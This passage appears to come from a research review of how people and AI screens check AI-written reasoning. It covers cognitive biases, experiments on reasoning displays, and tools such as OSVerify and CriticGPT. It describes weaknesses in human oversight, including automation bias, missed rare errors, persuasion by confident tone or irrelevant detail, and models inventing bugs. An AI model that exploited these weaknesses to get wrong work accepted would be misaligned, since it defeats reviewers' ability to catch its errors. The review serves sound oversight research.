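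Evans and colleagues studied what people said while thinking aloud to find the cause. When people mentioned only the conclusion, they accepted 73% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and wrongly rejected 70% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. When they worked from the premises to the conclusion, the figures were 54% and 30%. But people worked from the premises in only about a quarter of cases.

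This suggests that a reviewer should read the premises of a step before its conclusion. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999) tested a similar idea with 80 students in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*. The screen showed the premises either above or below the conclusion, sometimes with a three-second delay between them.

| | Premises first | Conclusion first |
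|---|---|---|
| Accepted valid arguments | 79% | 54% |
| Accepted invalid arguments | 56% | 43% |
| Accepted believable conclusions | 83% | 61% |
| Accepted unbelievable conclusions | 52% | 36% |

People distinguished better between valid and invalid arguments, and were quicker, when they saw the premises first. The gap was 23 percentage points, compared with 11 when they saw the conclusion first. But the order made no significant difference to belief bias, so seeing the premises first seems to help people reason without stopping their beliefs from affecting the answer. Hiding the conclusion might not stop that either, because Lambell and colleagues cite studies in which people drew their own conclusions from premises and still showed belief bias.

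For the most important inferences, it is still worth working out the result before reading the model's version. It is also worth searching for a counterexample, which gives the reviewer a specific task when the conclusion seems too obvious to question.

### Worse reasoning or a lower standard

In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that psychologists had misread these results for decades. In their view, believable conclusions make people more willing to say "valid" but don't make them reason any worse.

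The gap between how often a reader accepts valid and invalid arguments is an unreliable measure of reasoning, because it can change even when the reader's ability to tell them apart does not. Suppose a reader accepts any argument that seems stronger than some threshold. The perceived strengths of valid and invalid arguments follow bell curves of equal width, with valid arguments seeming one standard deviation stronger on average. If the threshold is halfway between the two averages, the reader accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. If the threshold falls by one standard deviation when the conclusion is believable, the reader accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones, and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

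A drop in that gap therefore doesn't prove that reasoning got worse, although earlier researchers assumed it did. But this simple model doesn't fully explain the 1983 results. For the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, it puts valid and invalid arguments about 0.7 standard deviations apart when the conclusion is believable and 1.4 apart when it isn't. Whether the remaining difference is real depends on the shapes of the two curves, and participants' yes-or-no answers reveal little about those shapes.

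In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) showed people two arguments and asked which one was valid, so being ready to say "valid" was no help. Belief had no effect on accuracy when both arguments were on the screen together, but people judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately when they could see only one set of premises at a time. This suggests that belief can change the reasoning itself. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) combined data from many experiments and concluded that belief doesn't change accuracy in general, although it does for some people. Belief bias is therefore probably mostly a shift in the threshold for calling an argument valid, with some change in reasoning for some readers.

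When a report recommends what everyone already wanted, a reviewer can counter the lower threshold for evidence by asking, before accepting an inference, whether the same evidence would have been enough if the report had recommended the opposite. Based on the experiment with two arguments on one screen, a stronger check may be to ask another model for the best case against the recommendation and read the two side by side.

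### Explanations that feel deeper than they are

Reviewers can also accept a step because they think they understand it, and that feeling can be unreliable. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again, this time lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Other researchers have found this overestimation, called the illusion of explanatory depth, in experts too.

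Part of the illusion of understanding may come from how the question is worded. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?", and that people may answer that easier question. They rate their understanding lower when the wording makes clear that the question is about the mechanism. This explanation makes little practical difference to a reviewer, who can still easily confuse knowing roughly what an argument is for with knowing why each step follows.

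Suppose a model's housing report states that higher interest rates will push up rents. Most readers will feel that they follow this. The steps might be that mortgages become more expensive, fewer people buy homes, more people compete for rented ones, and rents rise. But an argument for the opposite is almost as easy to write. People have less money after paying their debts, tenants can afford less, and rents fall. Someone who can produce both chains still hasn't understood why the first effect should outweigh the second, and the report needs a premise about that. A good test is for reviewers to write a short explanation of each doubtful inference in their own words, without looking at the text, because this task made Rozenblit and Keil's participants lower their ratings of their own understanding.

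Irrelevant technical detail can make a poor explanation more satisfying. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the phenomenon. Half of the explanations included a remark about the brain that added nothing. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the remark made bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on good ones. The researchers found the same pattern in students taking a cognitive neuroscience course.

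People generally prefer longer explanations, so the extra words might have made the explanations with added neuroscience more appealing. But a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that the effect did not depend on length or jargon. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, experts thought the added neuroscience made the good explanations worse. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features people like whether or not they help, including extra causes and a label that names the phenomenon without explaining it.

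Models can easily produce technical detail that doesn't support the conclusion. An engineering report might say that a pump keeps failing because of "recurrent operational instability", followed by two paragraphs on the metallurgy of its casing. The phrase only renames the failures, and the metallurgy may be accurate but irrelevant. A reader who accepts the explanation has misjudged whether the premises support the claim. To test this, the reviewer can cross out the technical passage and see whether the inference is any weaker. If it isn't, the passage shouldn't be linked to the conclusion in the dependency graph.

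### When the machine is usually right

People who work with a reliable automatic system tend to stop checking it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated hiring advice, quotes the usual definition of automation bias, which includes omission and commission errors. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem the system didn't flag, and a commission error by following the system's advice when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review connected this bias with complacency, which means monitoring a system less than one should. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises the review as saying that both bias and complacency involve paying too little attention to the system. Both also tend to get worse as workload rises.

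People can become worse at monitoring a system when it is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often. Even with an unreliable system, they noticed fewer failures than people who did the task by hand. This affects experts as well as novices. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people who operate systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

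Automation bias can affect whether a reviewer opens a source at all. If the first 20 citations in a report are accurate, the reviewer may take the 21st on trust. An AI reviewer that reports "no errors found" can lead a person to trust a whole section in the same way. One precaution is for the person to write down a verdict on the steps the conclusion depends on before seeing the AI reviewer's assessment. This follows from how the bias works, but the research above doesn't test it. Another is to decide in advance how many citations to open, so that a run of accurate ones doesn't lead the person to check fewer.

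Even people who keep looking miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with simulated airport baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

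If each step in an AI-written argument has a 0.99 probability of being right, about 1% of the steps will be wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks every step of a 300-step report that contains three errors. If the reviewer has a 0.07 probability of missing each error, the probability of finding all three is 0.93³, or about 0.80. If the probability of missing each error is 0.30, the probability of finding all three falls to 0.70³, or about 0.34. As models improve, errors become rarer and reviewers become more likely to miss each one, so the number of errors reviewers miss falls more slowly than the number the model makes.

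These figures come from people looking for objects in pictures, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people read arguments. One suggested cause is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing there". Another is that their minds wander, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider the main cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Either could also happen to someone 30 pages into a sound report.

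The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets: interrupting the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. For a reviewing team, the equivalent would be a short practice round on passages with planted errors before each session. Scattering planted errors through the real work is less promising, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among the images was no better than having two people screen them.

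Choosing which steps to check may help more. If the reviewer picks the 20 steps most likely to be wrong, perhaps 10% of them contain an error rather than 1%, so the reviewer encounters errors more often. This is another reason, besides saving time, to rank steps by how likely they are to be wrong.

### How well people judge other people's arguments

There is still good evidence that people can evaluate arguments. In 2016, Trouche and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then judged what they were told were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one was their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so they weren't simply being contrary.

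A theory by the psychologists Mercier and Sperber predicts this. It holds that people reason mainly to convince others and to avoid being misled by them, so they are lazy about their own arguments and fairly demanding about everyone else's. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* cites experiments by Claidière and colleagues in which a good argument for the surprising answer to a puzzle could pass from person to person without loss, because each person could work through it again. Even the 1983 experiments on belief bias support the theory to some extent. When people disliked the conclusion, they accepted about half of the valid arguments and only about a tenth of the invalid ones.

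The evidence is strongest for puzzles with a clear answer, where anyone who follows the argument can see that it is right, but most reports don't deal with questions of that kind. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* reviews studies in which people rated everyday arguments as better when they agreed with the claim. People are therefore partly selective in scrutinizing others' arguments, and they will scrutinize a report less when it tells them what they hoped to hear.

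A reviewer who did not help produce an AI's analysis is better placed to judge it, because the argument is someone else's. That advantage may fade as the reviewer prompts the model, corrects its draft and supplies its unstated premises, since much of the argument is then the reviewer's own. A reviewer who believes the conclusion may also fill gaps in the argument with bad reasons. In one of Claidière and colleagues' studies, participants who were told the correct answer to a puzzle and asked to convince someone else made up bad arguments, and none mentioned that the experimenters had given them the answer. It therefore makes sense for a colleague who took no part in the work to check the premises and repairs that the reviewer added.

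## Experiments on people reviewing AI reasoning

In several recent experiments, people read an AI's answer, with or without its reasoning, and decided whether to accept it. This task is closer to a reviewer's job than judging trivia or syllogisms, although the texts were much shorter than a report. Looking at false acceptances and false rejections separately is useful because a display that leads people to accept more right answers may also lead them to accept more wrong ones.

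### Seeing a summary or the full trace

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT. Each problem appeared beside an AI chat window, and participants had to send the AI at least one message before answering. One group saw only the AI's answer, a second saw a trace summary followed by the answer, and a third saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to see the answer. The AI alone got 5 of the 10 problems right, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 5.

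| | Answer only | Trace summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two groups both used GPT-5, so they can be compared fairly directly. The summary made people trust the AI more but didn't help them solve more problems. Part of the extra trust may have come from the questions the researchers asked, because people who saw reasoning also rated its usefulness after every problem. Sessions averaged 59 minutes for the summary group and 43 for the answer-only group.

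The low score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the third group used a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still differ in how they write and in how convincing their mistakes are. The button was another difference. Fernandes and colleagues hoped it would prompt people to think of an answer before seeing the AI's, and they argue that this makes the poor result more striking. They may be right, but their argument doesn't account for the change of model.

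All three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.7 to 2.4 problems on average. People who thought they had done well had hardly done better than the rest (the correlation between estimated and actual scores was about 0.1 in every group). Those who said they had planned and monitored their thinking more carefully overestimated slightly more. A reviewer's assurance that they checked something carefully is therefore weak evidence that they did. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence the AI caused.

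Participants also described how they used the AI. In the full-trace group, 35% relied on it as their main source of answers, while 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared. In the summary group, 28% relied on it and 29% compared. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some asked for a shorter one. One person who compared answers wrote that when the model's answer differed, they checked its reasoning against their own and kept their answer if they weren't persuaded. This is close to the earlier advice to work out a result before reading the model's. But participants chose their own approach, so the experiment doesn't show that this one works better.

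### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. These readers knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to find the answer. The researchers chose them because a reader who can solve the problem doesn't need the AI's reasoning. Each reader judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

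The experiment had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only DeepSeek R1's answer. Each of the other four groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they didn't record how R1 had reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgements correct |
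|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 46% | 54% |
| Trace summary | 66% | 49% | 56% |
| Full trace | 75% | 46% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Readers who saw only an argument for the answer accepted more right answers than the first group but also more wrong ones. Showing arguments both for and against the answer best protected readers against accepting wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this display improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

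The figures don't support that conclusion. Compared with the first group, readers with trace summaries also did better on both counts, and readers with full traces accepted many more right answers and rejected about as many wrong ones. Readers with full traces had the same overall accuracy (60.4%) as readers with two-sided arguments. The bell-curve model from the research on belief bias puts right and wrong answers about 0.57 standard deviations apart for readers with full traces, 0.54 for readers with two-sided arguments and 0.16 for readers who saw only the answer. Full traces and two-sided arguments therefore seem to have helped readers about equally, but two-sided arguments made them stricter.

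Even the benefit for wrong answers may be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and readers with two-sided arguments rejected seven percentage points more of them than those who saw only the answer. If the display had no effect and each person's four judgements were independent, a difference at least that large would still turn up about three times in ten. The experiment gives some reason to ask a model for the case against its own answer, but it needs repeating with far more people. The best group still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

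Readers were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument. They said the same of the actual trace in 57% of cases. When readers found a full trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 36% and 67%. Most of the answers whose traces readers found unhelpful were wrong, so a reader who can't make sense of a trace may have noticed a real problem.

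### Sources, contradictions and tone

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links to sources help people answer correctly. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each response included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

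| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

The values in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations increased agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. According to Palod and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. Sources helped whether the AI was right or wrong, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when it was wrong.

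Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and several wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 24% when they didn't. Careful people may click more, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources generally contained accurate and relevant information. A reviewer who opens a citation should look for the specific statement that supports or contradicts the claim.

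Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of these, generated by Theta, included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it also gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Dividing one number by the other shows that Brazil's share is just under half. People gave the right answer 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. But about 70% of people agreed with the wrong answer even when the explanation contained the evidence against it.

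Missing premises are harder to notice than contradictions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI explanation of whether something in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers altered many of the explanations and asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| What the researchers did to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
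|---|---|
| Left it sound | 16% |
| Removed a premise or step | 39% |
| Added a contradiction | 69% |
| Added an invented detail | 66% |

Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have reasonably thought the missing step too obvious to mention, so not every unreported omission was a reviewing mistake. But omissions were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six models. The researchers found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations, using another model as the judge and checking a sample by hand. People who read through an explanation and wait for something to look wrong will probably miss most omissions, so it makes sense to search for hidden premises as a separate task.

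People also trusted the system more when they agreed with its verdict (correlation 0.82). People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. As with belief bias, the conclusion seems to have influenced how people viewed the argument.

The same experiment varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50% of explanations with cautious wording such as "might" and "perhaps", 47% with neutral wording, and 41% with confident wording such as "definitely". These averages seem to include the sound explanations, since the figure for flawed ones alone was about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Deleting confident words before a review takes little effort and might make readers somewhat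 more willing to report errors.

A single sentence of certainty or doubt can also affect whether people accept an answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a model's answers to simple factual questions, along with its reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, 91% when it had no such statement, and 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt.

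Sun and colleagues also found that people accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% with incorrect reasoning. Someone who notices a mistake in the reasoning can still rightly accept the answer if the answer is correct, so the 86% may not show heavy overreliance. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami isn't on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California. The study is better evidence that expressions of certainty are persuasive than that people fail to notice bad reasoning. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

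### Graphs, code and labelled steps

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers check reasoning better when they can see its structure. In their experiment, 125 undergraduates each judged ten worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with four to seven steps per solution. When students thought a solution was wrong, they named the faulty step.

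One group read plain text. A second read text they could move through one step at a time, and a third read something like computer code, with a line for each calculation. The fourth saw an interactive graph, with boxes for quantities and arrows for the operations connecting them.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
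| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student reviewed contained a planted error. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have judged 90% correctly, more than any group's average, so the first column can't show whether the displays helped students distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The second column is better evidence, because someone guessing among four to seven steps would usually choose incorrectly. Students did significantly better on this measure with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text.

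It isn't clear that the graph itself was responsible. All three interactive displays also summarised the problem, put it beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour. The groups that used these displays didn't differ significantly from one another in how many solutions they judged correctly, and none differed significantly from the plain-text group in time. The paper also reports identical overall test statistics for accuracy, location and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors.

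In a 2025 study of Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method that colours the facts a response takes from the question, people checked highlighted responses faster but were more likely to believe them when they were wrong.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested a display that resembles a dependency graph more closely. A model labelled each part of its solution as a fact, a premise, an intermediate result and so on, and listed the earlier parts it used. Clicking on a part highlighted everything that part depended on. Eighty people each checked solutions to four grade-school problems. The model had got two of the four wrong on its own.

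People rated this labelled display as easier to use and more useful than others rated plain text, with average usefulness ratings of 5.83 and 5.43 out of 7. But those who used it judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for plain text, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Of the 37 people with the labelled display, 13 recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with plain text. The model wrote separate solutions for the two groups, so one group may have had harder mistakes to find. The labelled solutions were also about three times as long, partly because each step repeated the context it needed. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure.

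Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants. They used arithmetic, logic and factual problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then planted errors in some of the solutions.

| Format | False alarms | Errors located | Favourite format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
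| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, with how many agreed | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

Plain text did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose the one that solved smaller problems in order, which had the most false alarms.

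Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the difference between the lowest and highest false-alarm rates is probably only about three false alarms. The difference in how often people located errors is too large to dismiss so easily, but the formats also differed in wording and length. Only two of the formats had planted errors in the factual problems, so some comparisons involve different material.

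Lim and colleagues also asked people which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement between people ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was this low even though the solutions averaged fewer than four steps. People who divide up a long report for review probably shouldn't assume that they agree on which steps the conclusion depends on most.

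### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways that could affect whether structure or extra explanation helps.

| Study | AI answers or solutions that were wrong | Could readers check for themselves? | Did they have to locate errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Half | Yes, with effort | No |
| Palod and colleagues | Half | Mostly not | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Half | Sometimes, by opening sources | No |
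| Zhou and colleagues | Nine in ten | Yes | Yes |
| Schröppel | Half | Yes | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues | A mixture | Mostly yes | Yes |

A graph of a grade-school problem shows an undergraduate which numbers to add or multiply, and the undergraduate can then do the arithmetic. It would be less useful to someone who couldn't check any of the individual steps. In Palod and colleagues' study, the effect of an explanation also varied with what people knew. People who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without any explanation, compared with 64% when they saw a full trace. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 59% with a full trace. These subgroups were small, but an explanation may well be most useful to people who can't work out the answer and distract those who can.

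Having to name the faulty step probably makes people examine the steps instead of relying on a general impression. Some of Sun and colleagues' participants said they wanted separate steps so that they could see where bad information entered the reasoning. But Schröppel's participants also had to say where an error was, and they did no better with the more structured display. None of these studies compared people who had to locate errors with people who didn't. Reviewers could still name the most doubtful step before accepting an argument, since doing so takes little effort.

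The type of error could explain part of the difference between Zhou and colleagues' results and Schröppel's. Zhou and colleagues planted errors, while Schröppel used mistakes the model had made by itself. GPT-4o did better with planted errors in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests. People may too, since a mistake that misled the model may also seem reasonable to a reader.

How often the AI is wrong affects which display is best. In Palod and colleagues' study, half of the answers were wrong, and people did equally well overall with full traces and with arguments for and against. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, one display could work better than the other, even if people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study.

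| | Full trace | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 54 | 47 |
| Right answers rejected | 225 | 291 |

Two-sided arguments would prevent 7 false acceptances but cause 66 more false rejections, so they would be worth using only if a false acceptance did at least nine times as much harm as a false rejection. That could easily be true for a bridge design or a drug dose, but probably not for restaurant recommendations. Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge reviewers of a reliable AI, because someone who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would be right 90% of the time, compared with 72% for readers with full traces and 66% for readers with two-sided arguments.

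The acceptance rates would probably change in practice, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. These experiments may therefore overestimate how well people would do at work.

The texts were also short. The AI responses in Kim and colleagues' study had fewer than 180 words, and the solutions in the studies of structure usually had no more than seven steps. A reader can keep seven steps in mind without a diagram. Structure might help more in a 40-page report, where related claims can be many pages apart. But a graph of 300 claims would take time to read, and some of its links would probably be wrong.

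A team that regularly reviews long reports could test this on its own work. It could take old reports with known errors, give half the reviewers a dependency graph as well as the text, and compare how many errors each group locates in the same time. Errors that colleagues found in earlier reviews would make a more realistic test than invented ones. The team should also include some sound reports, so that reviewers can't do well by objecting to everything.

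## Using AI reviewers and sampling to reduce human work

When a model produces hundreds of candidate proofs or analyses, people can spend most of their time reading ones that turn out to be wrong. An AI reviewer can screen the candidates first and reject those in which it finds a serious error, so that people read only the rest. If the reviewer accepts a wrong candidate, an expert loses some hours reading it, but rejecting a correct one can do more harm because nobody will read it and notice that it was right.

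### How OSVerify screens proofs

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of OSVerify, the Stanford system that found two errors in GPT-6 Pro's proof of a conjecture. The system is meant to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

OSVerify splits a solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again. It stops at a set depth, or earlier if a part seems too small to divide. The usual depth of two gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, its two parts, and their four subparts.

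A model then searches each piece for errors. It also receives the problem and the complete solution, so it has access to definitions from elsewhere in the text. For each possible error, it identifies the claim or step and gives a reason the solution might fail there.

Next, a validator takes one proposed error at a time, again with the full problem and solution, and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error. The error's score is the share of "substantial" answers, and the solution's score is the highest score among its errors. OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold, so one confirmed serious error is enough.

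This rule suits proofs, but each proposed error adds a chance of rejecting a valid one. If the search proposes ten errors in a valid proof, and the validator has an independent 0.02 chance of wrongly confirming each, OSVerify rejects the proof with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. The threshold therefore has to be high enough for nearly all valid solutions to pass.

The design assumes that checking one alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested this on research-level problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When they compared a bad case with a good one, the model gave the bad one the higher score 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time for individual proposed errors. Guessing would give 50%. People could divide the work in the same way, by listing everything that looks suspicious before checking any of it.

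### How much reading a screen saves

Nie and colleagues measure the human work by the average number of candidates people review for each valid solution they keep:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

In this formula, p is the share of candidates that are valid. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid candidates that the screen rejects. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid candidates that it rejects. The 1 represents the review of the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid solutions people review along with it.

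Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 50 are valid, so p = 0.05. The table uses the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured on the research-level problems, with FNR = 0.05 for each screen. "Voting" means asking the model 16 times whether the whole solution is correct and rejecting the solution if enough answers are no.

| Screen | TNR | Invalid proofs left | Valid proofs left | Reviews per valid proof |
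|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 950 | 50 | 20 |
| Voting | 0.359 | 609 | 47.5 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 0.580 | 399 | 47.5 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 0.623 | 358 | 47.5 | 8.5 |

If each review takes eight hours, OSVerify would reduce the human work for each valid proof from 160 hours to about 75. The saving depends heavily on how rare valid proofs are. If half of the proofs were valid, people would need 2 reviews per valid proof without a screen and about 1.4 with OSVerify.

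Across three sets of mathematics problems, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions left for people by an average of 46% compared with voting. Training the validator to recognise substantial errors raised this to 57%. The researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they reported the results, so a team that had to set its threshold in advance might do somewhat worse. When no false rejections were allowed on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the untrained version with gpt-oss-120b could not reject any solutions, while the trained version still rejected 86% of the invalid ones.

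Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate checking problems beyond the checker's own ability. The newest models might have solved these problems themselves. For the eleven OpenAI preprints in which OSVerify found mistakes, they switched to a frontier model, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* identifies as GPT-6 Astra. The averages of 46% and 57% therefore don't show how well OSVerify works with that model.

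The preprints also show a limit of the one-error rule. A screen that rejected every paper with a nontrivial mistake would have rejected eleven papers that were worth repairing, since their main conclusions survived revision. For a finished manuscript, the list of errors is more useful than the decision to accept or reject it.

The review procedure may matter as much as the model. Twelve rounds of review by models including GPT-6 Astra missed a mistake in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. OSVerify found the mistake using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *Notes*, whose author helped develop OSVerify. This is only one case, so it could be luck.

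### Giving an AI's critique to a person

An AI reviewer can also list suspected errors for a person to check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code. To produce training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT learned to quote a passage and explain what was wrong with it.

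CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years of Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and longer critiques tended to contain more invented bugs as well as more real ones. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the model did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they probably helped mainly by removing invented bugs.

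Newer studies with people have mixed results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when the defendant doesn't respond. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and reduced the time per requirement by over 25%. Errors about the debtor's address fell by 48%. Each requirement is a narrow question that people can answer from the documents, much as they would check one premise against its source.

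In *EduPanel* (2026), experts found it harder to correct an AI judge of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct outputs. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

The kind of help people get may explain some of the difference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped them when the AI was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked single sentences for factual accuracy relied too much on the AI's verdict when it came with reasoning or a confidence score.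 An AI reviewer could therefore tell the person which step to examine and what to ask about it, and show its verdict only after the person has answered.

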